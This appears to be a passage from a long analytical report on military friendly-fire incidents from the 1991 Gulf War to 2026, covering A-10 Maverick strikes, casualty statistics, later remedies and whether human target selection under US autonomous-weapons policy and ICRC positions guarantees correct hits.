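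In the Warrior case, the people who most wanted to question the pilots could not make them answer. Anne Leech, whose son was among the dead, said on the day of the verdict that she did not want the pilots prosecuted, Stars and Stripes reported. She wanted to hear their version and know why they had done it. The next day she said they must be held responsible. The United States also kept its pilots from testifying at a British inquest into a 2003 friendly-fire death, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soldier’s death under U.S. fire called criminal*.

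## How often did this happen in 1991, and how did other weapons err?

US forces launched more than 5,000 Mavericks in the war, and three of them hit allied troops in the two strikes, so the error was very rare by that count. But US fire of all kinds killed 35 (24%) of the 148 Americans who died in battle. Neither figure measures how well pilots could tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones.

### The Pentagon's list

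The 35 deaths come from a list that the Pentagon released in August 1991. The list covers 28 cases in which US forces engaged other American forces, according to Deseret News' *Friendly fire killed 35 of 148 Americans in Gulf*. It does not include the Warrior strike because the victims were British.

| Type of incident | Incidents | Americans killed | Americans wounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground to ground | 16 | 24 | 57 |
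| Air to ground | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Ship to ship, shore to ship and ground to air | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The Maverick that hit Red Two caused seven of the eleven American deaths from air attack. With the nine British soldiers, the total is twenty, and Mavericks fired by A-10s caused sixteen of those deaths. The list also includes the A-10 attacks of 23 and 24 January, which killed nobody.

The version of the list that the Office of Technology Assessment reprinted includes, besides mistakes, an entry about tank crews who deliberately destroyed three damaged American tanks so that the Iraqis could not use them.

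Of fifteen US Army friendly-fire incidents, twelve involved direct fire from one armoured vehicle at another, and eleven of those happened at night, according to *Introduction and Historical Perspective* (1992), a chapter in a newsletter from the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned. The Warrior strike was unusual because it happened on a clear afternoon. In the closest American parallel, an armoured unit lost its bearings in the desert and attacked a US position in daylight, killing two soldiers and wounding nine, according to the Los Angeles Times.

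### Why the share was so high

Friendly fire's share of American battle deaths was high mainly because the Iraqis killed so few Americans. If the other 113 battle deaths had been 1,000, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have been about 3% of the total. American forces also did most of the shooting, so a soldier who was hit was more likely than in earlier wars to have been hit by his own side.

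Investigators were also better at recognising friendly fire. Only US forces fired tank shells made of depleted uranium, a metal that leaves detectable traces on whatever it hits. These traces helped raise the count from 11 deaths to 35. In several cases Iraqi rounds had hit the same vehicles, so without the traces investigators might have blamed the Iraqis.

In April 1992, the Pentagon also gave Congress the shortness of the war as a reason, saying it expected such incidents to become much less common as troops gained experience. Colonel David Sa'adah, an Army doctor, quoted this explanation in *Friendly Fire: Will We Get It Right This Time?* (1992). Inexperience may explain errors by tank crews in their first battle, but it is a weaker explanation for the Warrior strike, because A-10 units had been flying combat missions for almost six weeks by then.

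### Earlier wars

Before 1991, military writers often put friendly fire at about 2% of casualties. The figure came from Lieutenant Colonel Charles Shrader's 1982 Army study of 269 incidents. But a collection of known incidents cannot establish what share of all casualties friendly fire caused, because it leaves out cases that nobody recognised or recorded.

A better method is to find out who fired at each person killed or wounded in a campaign. Captain James Hopkins, a battalion surgeon in the Second World War, did this on the Pacific island of New Georgia and in Burma. He kept a diary of the casualties who reached his aid station and interviewed the survivors afterwards. Larger Army teams later did similar work on Bougainville, another Pacific island, and in Vietnam, where they also used autopsies. The table shows only deaths, with most cases adjusted to the Army's narrower definition of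 fratricide.

| Survey | Deaths examined | Deaths from friendly fire | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 99 | 13 | 13% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 392 | 60 | 15% |
| Bougainville, autopsies only | 91 | 22 | 24% |
| Vietnam, autopsies, 1967–68 | 500 | 51 | 10% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 146 | 35 | 24% |

The total of 146 deaths comes from the Pentagon's final report, which lists two fewer than the August announcement. The 35 friendly-fire deaths include the seven Marines in Red Two, although the Army's definition would exclude them if the missile malfunctioned. Not counting them as friendly-fire deaths lowers the 1991 share to 19%.

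The surveys have weaknesses too. Doctors on Bougainville chose bodies for autopsy based on workload and the condition of the remains, so the 24% may not be typical. The Vietnam figure covers only deaths from four types of weapon that almost certainly belonged to US or allied troops, and the real share was probably higher. Most of the fighting was also on foot in jungle. Still, every survey found far more than 2%, so the Gulf War's share was high but not as unusual as it seemed in 1991.

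Sa'adah considered even the 1991 figures to be minimums. Investigators had looked into suspicious deaths, but there was no indication that they had established who fired in every case.

### What caused earlier incidents

The Army also sorted 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam by cause. It attributed 45% to poor coordination, 26% to misidentification and 19% to inexperience, and could not explain the remaining 10%. These incidents involved weapons such as tank guns, so the percentages do not apply directly to aircraft. Air attacks and artillery together caused almost three quarters of all friendly-fire incidents in earlier twentieth-century wars.

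Putting each incident in one category also hides how mistakes combine. The Warrior strike, for example, could go under either coordination or misidentification.

Training exercises help with this problem because researchers can examine what information would have stopped each shot. At the Army's National Training Center in California, vehicles fire lasers at one another and computers record the hits. A RAND study of 83 mock battles there found eighteen cases of fratricide. Half could have been prevented if the crew had known where a neighbouring friendly unit was, and another third if it had known the position of an isolated friendly vehicle. In the remaining sixth, friendly and enemy vehicles were close together, and the crew would have needed a device to tell them apart.

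### One Maverick in 1,760

Air & Space Forces Magazine put the number of Mavericks launched at 5,278. The three that hit allied vehicles were about one in every 1,760 launched.

Published totals differ slightly. Frontline's *Listing of Munitions Employed in Desert Storm* gives 5,296 Mavericks, which would make the rate one in 1,765. *Air-Delivered Munitions in Desert Storm*, a table based on the Gulf War Air Power Survey, says it is unclear whether the Survey's figures for weapons used include some that pilots jettisoned or lost in crashes. A few dozen missiles either way would barely change the rate.

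The count of three hits matters much more. If the missile on 29 January malfunctioned, only two Mavericks hit friendly vehicles because pilots had misidentified them, or one in 2,639. Those two came from the same flight and the same mistake about location. Even if all three hits had been independent, such a small count would be statistically compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about one in 600 to one in 8,500.

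The bigger problem is that most launches could not have hit friendly troops, even if the pilot misidentified the target. For more than five weeks, aircraft attacked an Iraqi army that was mostly dug in on its own side of the border. Once the ground offensive began, they worked well ahead of the advancing troops. *Air Campaign Against the Iraqi Army in the Kuwaiti Theater of Operations* (Frostic, 1994), a RAND study for the US Air Force, found that there was little demand for close air support during the offensive. Air Force pilots flew 1,485 close-support sorties in the ground war. Even if A-10s and F-16s had flown all of them, those sorties would have been only 7% of the two types' total for the war.

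It is unknown how many Mavericks were launched within reach of friendly vehicles, and the friendly-fire rate among those launches depends heavily on that number. To use two invented fractions, the rate would be one in 88 if one launch in 20 was within reach, and about one in 18 if one in 100 was. The real fraction would have to include launches by pilots who had strayed over friendly troops without knowing it, as happened on 26 February.

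The rate also leaves out mistakes that harmed no friendly troops. A pilot who fired at a decoy, a wreck or a truck he took for a tank had misidentified his target, but his error did not count as friendly fire. Properly measuring how well pilots told targets apart from other objects would require recording what they thought each object was, including those they decided not to attack, and then checking what it was.

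The measure preferred in the Army's lessons-learned newsletter had a similar problem. It compared the 107 Americans killed or wounded by friendly fire with at least 20,000 enemy casualties, and the newsletter concluded that the rate was "probably well under 1 percent". Killing more Iraqis who were nowhere near American troops would have lowered that rate without making anyone better at recognising friends, though the comparison may help a commander judge how much of the army's fire went astray.

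### The Apache strike of 17 February

The Apache case is unusually well documented because the helicopters recorded the crews' conversations and the view through their sights. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) concluded that human error was the primary cause.

A US task force had crossed into Iraq and formed a line of vehicles facing north. Its crews reported enemy vehicles beyond the line and fired an anti-tank missile at some of them. Shortly after midnight, three Apaches went to find the reported vehicles in blowing sand with no moonlight. The battalion commander led from the gunner's seat. He had objected to the mission because the targets were so close to friendly troops, but his brigade commander told him to launch.

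On the way, he typed the reported enemy position into the helicopter's computer. He later saw two vehicles to the east and measured their position with a laser, and the computer stored that as well. When he called up the stored positions, the screen did not show which he had typed in and which the laser had measured, and he read out the wrong one.

He was therefore giving the ground commander a position that had originally come from the ground troops. The ground commander recognised it as the spot his men had fired at earlier and told him to attack. Both were relying on the same report, although their agreement sounded like confirmation from two independent sources. The battalion commander made the mistake at least three times before firing.

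The navigation evidence clearly points to his error rather than an equipment fault. His computer had stored a position for the vehicles within a few hundred metres of the one ground troops later measured by satellite navigation. The vehicles were just behind the American line, about 2.3 kilometres further south than the position he read out. A gunner in another Apache also got a reading behind the line, but he doubted his equipment because the two commanders agreed with each other.

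The directions they gave over the radio did not fit either. The battalion commander reported that he was at 23.3 on the map's north–south scale and facing 70 degrees, slightly north of due east. The position he had read out was at 27.0, 3.7 kilometres further north. On that heading, a vehicle there would have been almost 11 kilometres away (3.7 ÷ cos 70°), but the vehicles in his sight were about 3.4 kilometres away.

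His cannon jammed after a few rounds, so he fired two Hellfire missiles. "I hope they're not friendlies," he said as he fired the first. The missiles destroyed a Bradley and an M113, killing two soldiers and wounding six. The Hellfire flies to a laser spot on the target, and both went where he aimed. GAO rejected the argument that the jammed cannon was to blame, because the other two Apaches had working guns and could have fired warning shots.

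The division commander removed the battalion commander from his post for taking part in the shooting instead of directing the other crews. GAO agreed with the Army's overall findings but criticised its investigators for not considering fatigue. The battalion commander had slept less than three hours.

Two days earlier, another gunner in the battalion had fired a Hellfire at a Bradley in daylight and clear weather. He had mistaken it for an enemy vehicle, but the missile missed because he had also selected the wrong sight. The crew was unhurt, so the casualty figures do not reflect the misidentification. The attack is also missing from the Pentagon's list, although that list includes other incidents in which nobody was hurt.

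### Missiles that went to American radars

The high-speed anti-radiation missile, or HARM, homes in on radar signals. Aircraft fired HARMs at the radars that guided Iraqi air defences, but at least four apparently switched to American radars in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

On 2 February, a HARM from an Air Force F-4G, a radar-attack aircraft, failed to acquire its intended target properly and locked onto a US Army radar instead, wounding two soldiers. On 23 February, another HARM hit a Marine radar unit, killing one Marine and wounding another. The Pentagon could not establish where that missile had come from. It also suspected that HARMs had landed near two American frigates, USS *Nicholas* on 4 February and USS *Jarrett* on 24 February. Nobody was hurt, and the only damage was slight, to the *Nicholas*.

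In the best-explained case, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, a HARM fired at an Iraqi radar lost the signal, searched for it and locked onto a US radar nearby. The missile selected the wrong target after launch, but people had decided to fire it where American radars were operating, so human planning was part of the cause. For the missile of 23 February, it is unclear whether the crew or the missile selected the wrong target, because nobody knows what the crew had aimed at.

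In the Apache strike, by contrast, the equipment measured the right position and the missiles went where the gunner aimed, but he had chosen American vehicles. The Warrior strike was a similar case. According to the official explanation, Red Two was closer to the HARM cases.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Each weapon's rate is the number of known cases divided by the number of missiles launched. The Hellfire total comes from Frontline, and the HARM total is a minimum.

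| Missile | Cases counted | Missiles launched | Crude rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | 3 hits | 5,278 | 1 in 1,760 |
| Hellfire | 2 hits | 3,065 | 1 in 1,530 |
| Hellfire, with the miss two days earlier | 3 | 3,065 | 1 in 1,020 |
| HARM | 2 hits | More than 1,000 | Below 1 in 500 |
| HARM, with the suspected near misses | 4 | More than 1,000 | Below 1 in 250 |

The figures do not support the conclusion that the HARM was the most dangerous or that the missiles whose targets people chose were safer. Counting one extra Hellfire raises the Hellfire's rate by half, and including the suspected cases near the ships doubles the HARM's. The Maverick figure also combines two deliberate attacks on the wrong vehicles with an apparent malfunction.

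The missiles also endangered friendly forces under different conditions. A HARM could threaten any American radar switched on within its reach, including those on ships, while a Maverick or Hellfire crew could misidentify a friendly vehicle only if one came into view. A fair comparison would need the number of missiles that flew within reach of friendly forces, which the launch totals do not show separately.

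## Did the remedies adopted after 1991 prevent the same error?

The remedies did not prevent the same error. On 28 March 2003, during the US-led invasion of Iraq, A-10 pilots again mistook British armoured vehicles for Iraqi ones and killed a soldier. They saw the orange panels that marked the vehicles as friendly, but took them for rocket launchers. The remedies may still have helped. Friendly fire killed far fewer Americans in 2003 than in 1991, plausibly in part because forces knew better where friendly units were.

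### What the remedies were for

The British board of inquiry into the Warrior strike wanted pilots to acknowledge target coordinates. It also recommended that the Ministry of Defence look for a system that would let aircrew recognise friendly vehicles. In November 1991 Archie Hamilton, the armed forces minister, told the Commons that studies on both were under way (Hansard, 1991). It is odd that the acknowledgement needed a study, because pilots can read back a grid reference by radio, whereas a recognition system needed new equipment. By June 1992 the Defence Research Agency was assessing short-term solutions and longer-term options, Hamilton said in a later answer in Hansard.

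Two other remedies came from wider military reforms: networks that show where friendly units are, and more training between forces that expect to fight together.

| Error | Remedy | State of the remedy in the 2003 invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Looking in the wrong place | Coordinates in the brief, acknowledged by the pilot | Needed no equipment, but depended on pilots and controllers doing it |
| Failing to recognise a friendly vehicle | Better markings and electronic identification | Orange and thermal panels; no electronic system for identifying British ground vehicles |
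| Both of these | Shared position data | Up to nine US tracking systems, in limited numbers |
| Poor coordination between forces | Joint training and liaison | Too little of both, according to a British inquiry |

### British equipment from 1991 to 2007

In August 2002 the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, concluded that the ministry had done little in a decade to reduce the risk (Public Finance, *PAC attacks MoD over friendly-fire risks*, 2002). The National Audit Office's *Combat Identification* cited research on recent British army exercises suggesting that about 12% of ground engagements could involve fratricide. The ministry replied that there was "no technical panacea" and that Britain had had no such incidents since the Gulf War, The Independent reported. That record was weak evidence of safety, because British troops had not fought another ground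 war on that scale.

In February 2003 a British defence minister, Adam Ingram, told MPs that the forces would acquire more identification equipment in time for a possible Gulf operation (Hansard, 2003). Between 22 and 30 March, four friendly-fire incidents killed six British servicemen. A US Patriot air-defence missile shot down a Tornado jet, one British tank fired on another, an A-10 attacked a British patrol, and a Royal Marine died when his landing craft came under fire.

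The ministry had also printed 60,000 cards to make troops more aware of the problem. The cards reached the Gulf, but logistical problems prevented their distribution. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, published in 2007, suggested that they could have helped prevent any of the four incidents. That seems doubtful for the A-10 and Patriot incidents, because the cards were for British troops and Americans made those mistakes.

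By then, over half of the ministry's identification equipment programmes had been delayed, deferred or changed in scope in the previous four years. The Public Accounts Committee did not expect a system for identifying targets on the battlefield until early in the next decade, about twenty years after the Warrior strike. It credited the ministry with some progress in air and naval operations. The committee found that the ministry had built a database of incidents going back to 1950 but had done only limited analysis of it. The ministry therefore had little basis for judging which remedies worked.

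### Putting friendly positions on a map

US forces made more progress with sharing the positions of friendly, or "blue", forces. During the invasion they experimented with as many as nine systems, which often could not exchange information, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* (2004). In 2001, GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* had already described a range of equipment that had historically been unable to work together effectively.

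The most widely used system was the Army's FBCB2, a network of rugged laptops that used satellite links to show friendly units on a digital map. A crew saw its own position update within 10 to 15 seconds, but other units' positions took several minutes. Enemy positions rarely appeared because somebody had to enter them by hand. The Marines had a separate network that relayed data through line-of-sight towers, and fast-moving troops often moved out of its range.

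A vehicle driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 1.5 kilometres in three minutes, so a tank gunner could not safely use the map to decide whether the vehicle in his sight was friendly. But a three-minute delay would hardly have mattered in the Warrior strike, because C Company had halted. Even a ten-minute-old map would have shown British troops beneath the aircraft and exposed the mistake.

In 2003, however, pilots generally did not have that map. They located friendly troops through radio calls or by looking out of the cockpit. The Air Force planned to test sending FBCB2 positions directly to cockpit displays in July 2004, more than thirteen years after the Warrior strike. Even ground units had little of the equipment, partly because satellite capacity was limited.

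### The attack of 28 March 2003

Two A-10s from the Idaho Air National Guard had been attacking Iraqi artillery and rocket launchers north of Basra. Four light armoured vehicles of the Blues and Royals, a British cavalry regiment, were patrolling ahead of the main British force. From about 12,000 feet, the pilots saw Iraqi vehicles to the north and the British patrol less than five kilometres to the west.

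The pilots noticed orange panels on the roofs of the western group of vehicles and spent five minutes trying to identify it, according to the Los Angeles Times. A controller had assured them that no friendly forces were nearby. But according to British press accounts of the cockpit recording, the pilots had asked about the area around the Iraqi vehicles and never gave the controller an exact grid reference for the vehicles to the west. They eventually decided that the orange objects were rocket launchers. One pilot wanted artillery to fire a marker round to clear up the confusion, but the other attacked without waiting for it.

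That pilot made two passes with his cannon. The attack killed Matty Hull, a 25-year-old soldier, and wounded four others. Almost immediately, a radio call alerted the pilots to their mistake, and they called off a third pass.

Neither pilot fired a Maverick, so the attack provides no evidence about the missile's tracking. It does provide evidence about the decision to fire, which is what went wrong over C Company. In 1991 the panels may have been impossible to see from the height at which the A-10s flew. In 2003 the pilots saw the panels but persuaded themselves that they were something else. They had been hunting rocket launchers and had received what sounded like an assurance that no friendly forces were there, so a brighter panel would probably not have changed their minds.

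A grid reference might have prevented the error. If the pilots had given one for the vehicles and waited, a controller could have checked it against the position of the British patrol. If the press accounts are right, the pilots also repeated the most dangerous mistake of 1991 by applying an assurance about one place to vehicles in another.

### Three findings about one attack

The American inquiry concluded that the shooting was a "tragic accident". Lieutenant Colonel Mark Ballesteros, a Pentagon spokesman, said the pilots had followed the procedures for engaging targets. A British military inquiry completed in 2004 attributed the shooting more broadly to poor communications, limited training, too little time for liaison between the two forces, confusing markings on the British vehicles, and one pilot's heavy workload.

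In March 2007 Andrew Walker, the coroner, ruled that the killing was unlawful and "criminal", and said the pilots should have flown lower to identify the convoy. As in the 1992 inquest, the United States did not let the pilots testify, and the ruling was not binding on them.

The most important factual dispute is whether the pilots had permission to fire. CBS News' *Coroner Says U.S. Friendly Fire A Crime* reported that Staff Corporal Stuart Matthews, a British forward air controller in the area, told the inquest that the controller in charge of the A-10s, codenamed Manila Hotel, had not given permission. If Matthews was right, the American finding makes sense only if the rules allowed the pilots to attack without clearance, or if investigators accepted that the pilots honestly thought they had it. Walker could not check because the United States refused to give him its rules of engagement.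 It also blacked out 11 of about 1,110 lines in the investigation report. Hull's family believed the missing lines came from an interview with Manila Hotel.

Walker's stronger point was that the pilots could have done more to identify the vehicles before attacking. He also found no evidence that they had acted in self-defence, but pilots in a war may attack enemy forces that are not threatening them. The pilots saw the panels and considered what they were, which seems to make the British finding about confusing markings less important. The claim that they followed procedure is the hardest of the findings to accept on the evidence that became public.

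The British inquiry was also slow, taking 14 months against a ministry target of 14 weeks. Publication took another 20 months, mainly because of efforts to persuade the Americans to declassify their report. Until then, other pilots would have had to learn any lessons from another source.

### When the controller is wrong

Five days before the attack on the Blues and Royals, A-10s had attacked a US Marine unit, Charlie Company, at Nasiriyah in southern Iraq. In that case the pilots had a controller's approval. Air Force and Marine Corps investigators determined in a 900-page report that a Marine air controller on the ground, south of Charlie Company, had called in the strikes because he mistakenly believed his unit was the farthest north. The summary of the report in Air & Space Forces Magazine does not name the weapons, so it does not show whether the A-10s fired Mavericks.

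The Marines had responded to the attacks of January 1991 by giving their own controllers more authority over aircraft near their troops. That helps when the controller knows where everyone is, but at Nasiriyah the controller was mistaken and officially cleared the attack. Reading back the coordinates would not have helped either, because the pilots could have repeated them correctly and still attacked Charlie Company. A shared map was the remedy most likely to work, provided that it showed Charlie Company's vehicles and the controller had time to look at it.

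A pilot can also attack the wrong place despite having the right target information. On 4 September 2006, an American A-10 strafed Canadian troops in Afghanistan, killing Private Mark Graham and injuring 36 others. The Canadian inquiry found that the pilot had mistaken a garbage fire at the Canadians' position for his target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Error Caused Friendly Fire*. The changing light at dawn contributed to the mistake. The A-10s of 1991 had no targeting pod, a camera and sensor unit mounted under the aircraft. This pilot had one, but he fired without checking the target through it or his head-up display.

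### Did the ground remedies work at all?

A preliminary analysis attributed about 11% of the 115 US battle deaths in March and April 2003 to friendly fire, compared with 24% in 1991. Friendly-fire deaths fell by more than half, from 35 to about 13. Deaths from other causes fell slightly, from 113 to about 102, so heavier losses to the enemy do not explain the lower percentage. Admiral Edmund Giambastiani, who led US Joint Forces Command, told Congress that friendly fire had declined even though aircraft and ground troops worked together much more closely than in 1991.

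That is encouraging, but it does not show which remedy was responsible. The two wars differed in length, in the number of troops and in how the Iraqis fought, and one bad incident can change totals this small. Position sharing is the best candidate because it addressed the most common cause in RAND's study of mock battles, but it would have helped ground troops most. A Pentagon review of training and combat in the 1990s found that about 90% of fratricides were ground forces firing on other ground forces, and 10% involved air attack.

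The evidence that the remedies worked is weaker for pilots attacking ground targets. The attacks of 2003 and 2006 show that a visible marking, a controller's clearance and a better sensor can each fail when someone is already convinced that the target is hostile. The most useful check is to compare the target's exact position with the known positions of friendly troops before an attack. In 1991, the assistant DALO made this comparison a few minutes too late.

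### Aircraft that could identify themselves electronically

Aircraft have had an electronic query-and-reply system called identification friend or foe (IFF), which the Warriors lacked. The record of mistaken attacks on aircraft therefore gives some idea of how much such a system could help vehicles.

Electronic identification does not prevent every error. *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026) recounts that US F-15 pilots tried it without success, then made a single visual pass each, before shooting down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds, partly because external fuel tanks gave them a similar outline. The crew of an airborne radar aircraft knew that Black Hawks were in the area but did not tell the pilots. In 2003, the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado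 also got no reply to its query. Investigators listed the state of the Tornado's IFF among several contributing factors.

The best-documented recent case is the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which fired on two US Navy Super Hornets over the Red Sea on the night of 21–22 December 2024. The ship was defending an aircraft carrier group against drones and missiles from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected, and another passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet. The ship's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

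The Navy's 152-page investigation, released in December 2025, describes serious equipment faults. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, failed for about three hours that evening but came back about two hours before the shooting. The ship's IFF had broken down intermittently for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship had also restricted its main radar until shortly before the shooting so that a helicopter could land.

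These faults made friendly jets look like unknown aircraft, and people then decided to treat them as missiles. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the captain ordered the attack on what the crew had identified as an anti-ship missile. Investigators concluded that his decision was wrong given the information available to him and "neither responsible nor prudent". Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

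The equipment and the decision are harder to separate than that division suggests, because a missing reply, like an unseen panel, is weak evidence that a contact is hostile if friendly forces often fail to give the signal. To use invented rates, suppose hostile missiles never reply and friendly jets fail to reply one time in a hundred. Silence then makes the odds that a contact is hostile a hundred times higher. If friendly jets fail to reply half the time, silence only doubles the odds. A crew therefore needs to know when its IFF is faulty. Investigators found that an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working contributed to the error on the *Gettysburg*.

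The Navy's public summary is one-sided. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blamed too little integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, but did not mention IFF. Training was certainly a problem, as the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had missed the planning for that day's strikes. But a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault also affected other types of ship. Since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in its Aegis combat system and has started 15 training initiatives.

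Two cases in 2026 suggest that the wider problem remains. In early March, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es, and all six crew members survived. Early reports attributed the attack to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Both aircraft types carry IFF, and it was unclear why the system had not prevented the attack, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026).

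On 4 December, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary military statement quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). The pilot survived. The military did not identify the other aircraft or say whether it had fired a weapon, so it is too early to tell whether identification equipment failed.

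Two days later, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", according to *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* (Frank, 2026). Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said troops were owed "the most accurate terminology". The new term describes the Warrior strike well, but it would be a poor description of the loss of Red Two if the missile malfunctioned.

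## Does human selection guarantee that a weapon hits the right target?

A lock before launch shows that a person picked something on a screen, but it does not guarantee that the weapon will hit the right target. Even the governments and organisations that argue most strongly for human control of weapons claim only that human judgement is necessary for a lawful attack, makes mistakes less likely, or leaves somebody answerable for them.

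### The argument for a guarantee

The strong claim rests on three premises:

1. A person chooses the object.
2. That person knows what the object is.
3. The weapon attacks that object.

If all three are true, and the person wants to hit only the enemy, the weapon hits the right object. This reasoning is sound, but human selection ensures only that a person chooses the target. The person relies on briefings, navigation and eyesight to know what the target is, and the weapon's tracker determines what it attacks.

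On 26 February the missiles hit the two vehicles the pilots had chosen, but the pilots did not know what the vehicles were. At Observation Post 4, if the malfunction finding is right, the pilot chose an Iraqi tank and may have known what it was, but the missile hit something else.

The Marine investigators called malfunction only the "most likely cause", but even if they were wrong, the argument for a guarantee fails because each of the other explanations also makes at least one premise false. If the pilot locked onto Red Two by mistake, he did not know what he had chosen, like the pilots who fired on the Fusiliers. If the seeker slipped off the tank just before launch and he didn't notice, he fired at an object he had never chosen.

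Human selection guarantees the right target only if "selection" is defined to exclude mistaken identifications. By that definition, the A-10 leader never selected the Warrior, because he believed it was an Iraqi tank. The definition does not protect anyone, because people can tell only after an attack whether the pilot's choice met it. When he fires, a Warrior gives as good a lock as a T-55, and he feels equally sure of both.

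### Operator-selected weapons in US policy

The main American policy on this subject is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In July 2026, Noah Tan argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions needed only an update.

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A Maverick that the pilot locks onto a target before launch is semi-autonomous. So is a fire-and-forget missile that finds its target after launch, if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that its seeker will detect only what the operator selected.

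A "specific group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. An operator could therefore select the formation of fifty tanks that the pilots thought they saw on 26 February, but a weapon that searched for any T-55 would be autonomous.

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends on how it is intended to work. A Maverick that loses its lock and hits something nobody chose is still semi-autonomous, because it was not intended to select its own target. The directive defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". "Identification" could mean singling an object out or recognising it correctly, and the definition does not require the operator to be right.

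A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets and time the shot, as long as the operator controls which targets to engage. An operator could therefore approve a target that software had identified, with no independent way to check the identification, and the target would still count as operator-selected. The 1991 pilots, by contrast, had to judge for themselves what was on the screen.

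The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides manually, and it gives laser-guided and wire-guided weapons as examples. A person does more to guide these than any other guided weapons, keeping the sight or the laser on the target until impact. The TOW that hit Green Two and the Hellfires that hit the Bradley and the M113 were of this kind, and together they killed six Americans.

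Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before the forces receive them. Before development, the officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets". Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review but still need realistic testing, a legal review and trained operators. The exemption makes sense if the main danger is a machine choosing the wrong target, but less sense if a person might do so, as happened with the Fusiliers.

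The Pentagon does not promise that operator-selected weapons will hit the right target. Its directive aims to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels", and specifies that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a force could achieve by never attacking. The directive's definition of failure covers human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, as well as malfunctions, jamming and decoys. Both explanations for the loss of Red Two would count as failures, which makes this definition more useful than a definition of fratricide that excludes cases blamed on the missile.

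The Warrior strike is hard to classify under the definition of an unintended engagement, which is force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend" as targets. The pilots intended to hit the two vehicles, but their commanders did not, and nobody intended to hit British soldiers, so it is sensible to read the definition as including the strike. But a weapon's recorded data might not show that anything unintended happened, because the missile hit the vehicle the operator had selected.

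One requirement directly relevant to malfunctions is that a weapon must end its attack or get more input from its operator if it cannot complete the attack within the time, area and other limits the operator intended. The 1991 Maverick had no link for receiving that input. A missile with a link could signal that it had lost its target, but the operator would have only a few seconds to respond.

The United States requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that chooses its own targets can meet this standard. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials and commentators often cite a requirement for a "human in the loop" that does not exist.

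Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others, urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch also noted that the 2023 version of the directive dropped the word "human" before "operator". That changes little, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

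### What the Red Cross and the UN conference claim

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants new binding rules on autonomous weapons. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) described these as weapons that strike when something in their surroundings matches a general target profile. The person who activates one cannot know beforehand whom or what it will hit, or exactly when or where.

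A Maverick pilot decides which object the missile should hit, and roughly when. The pilots on 26 February knew which vehicles they were about to strike but were wrong about who was in them.

The ICRC would let some weapons select their own targets. In an advocacy paper that August, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. It would allow others if people controlled them by limiting the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. For example, a weapon that could attack only incoming missiles around a warship might be acceptable even though a machine chose each target.

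In its answers to common questions on military AI, the ICRC calls human judgement "essential to ensuring compliance" with the law of war and protecting civilians. An ICRC submission to the UN Secretary-General quotes a UN expert group's 2023 report, which found that control over autonomous weapons "is needed to uphold compliance with international law". Both statements describe human judgement or control as necessary, but neither implies that it is enough.

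That expert group belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the 128 member states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention makes decisions by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states opposed. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one.

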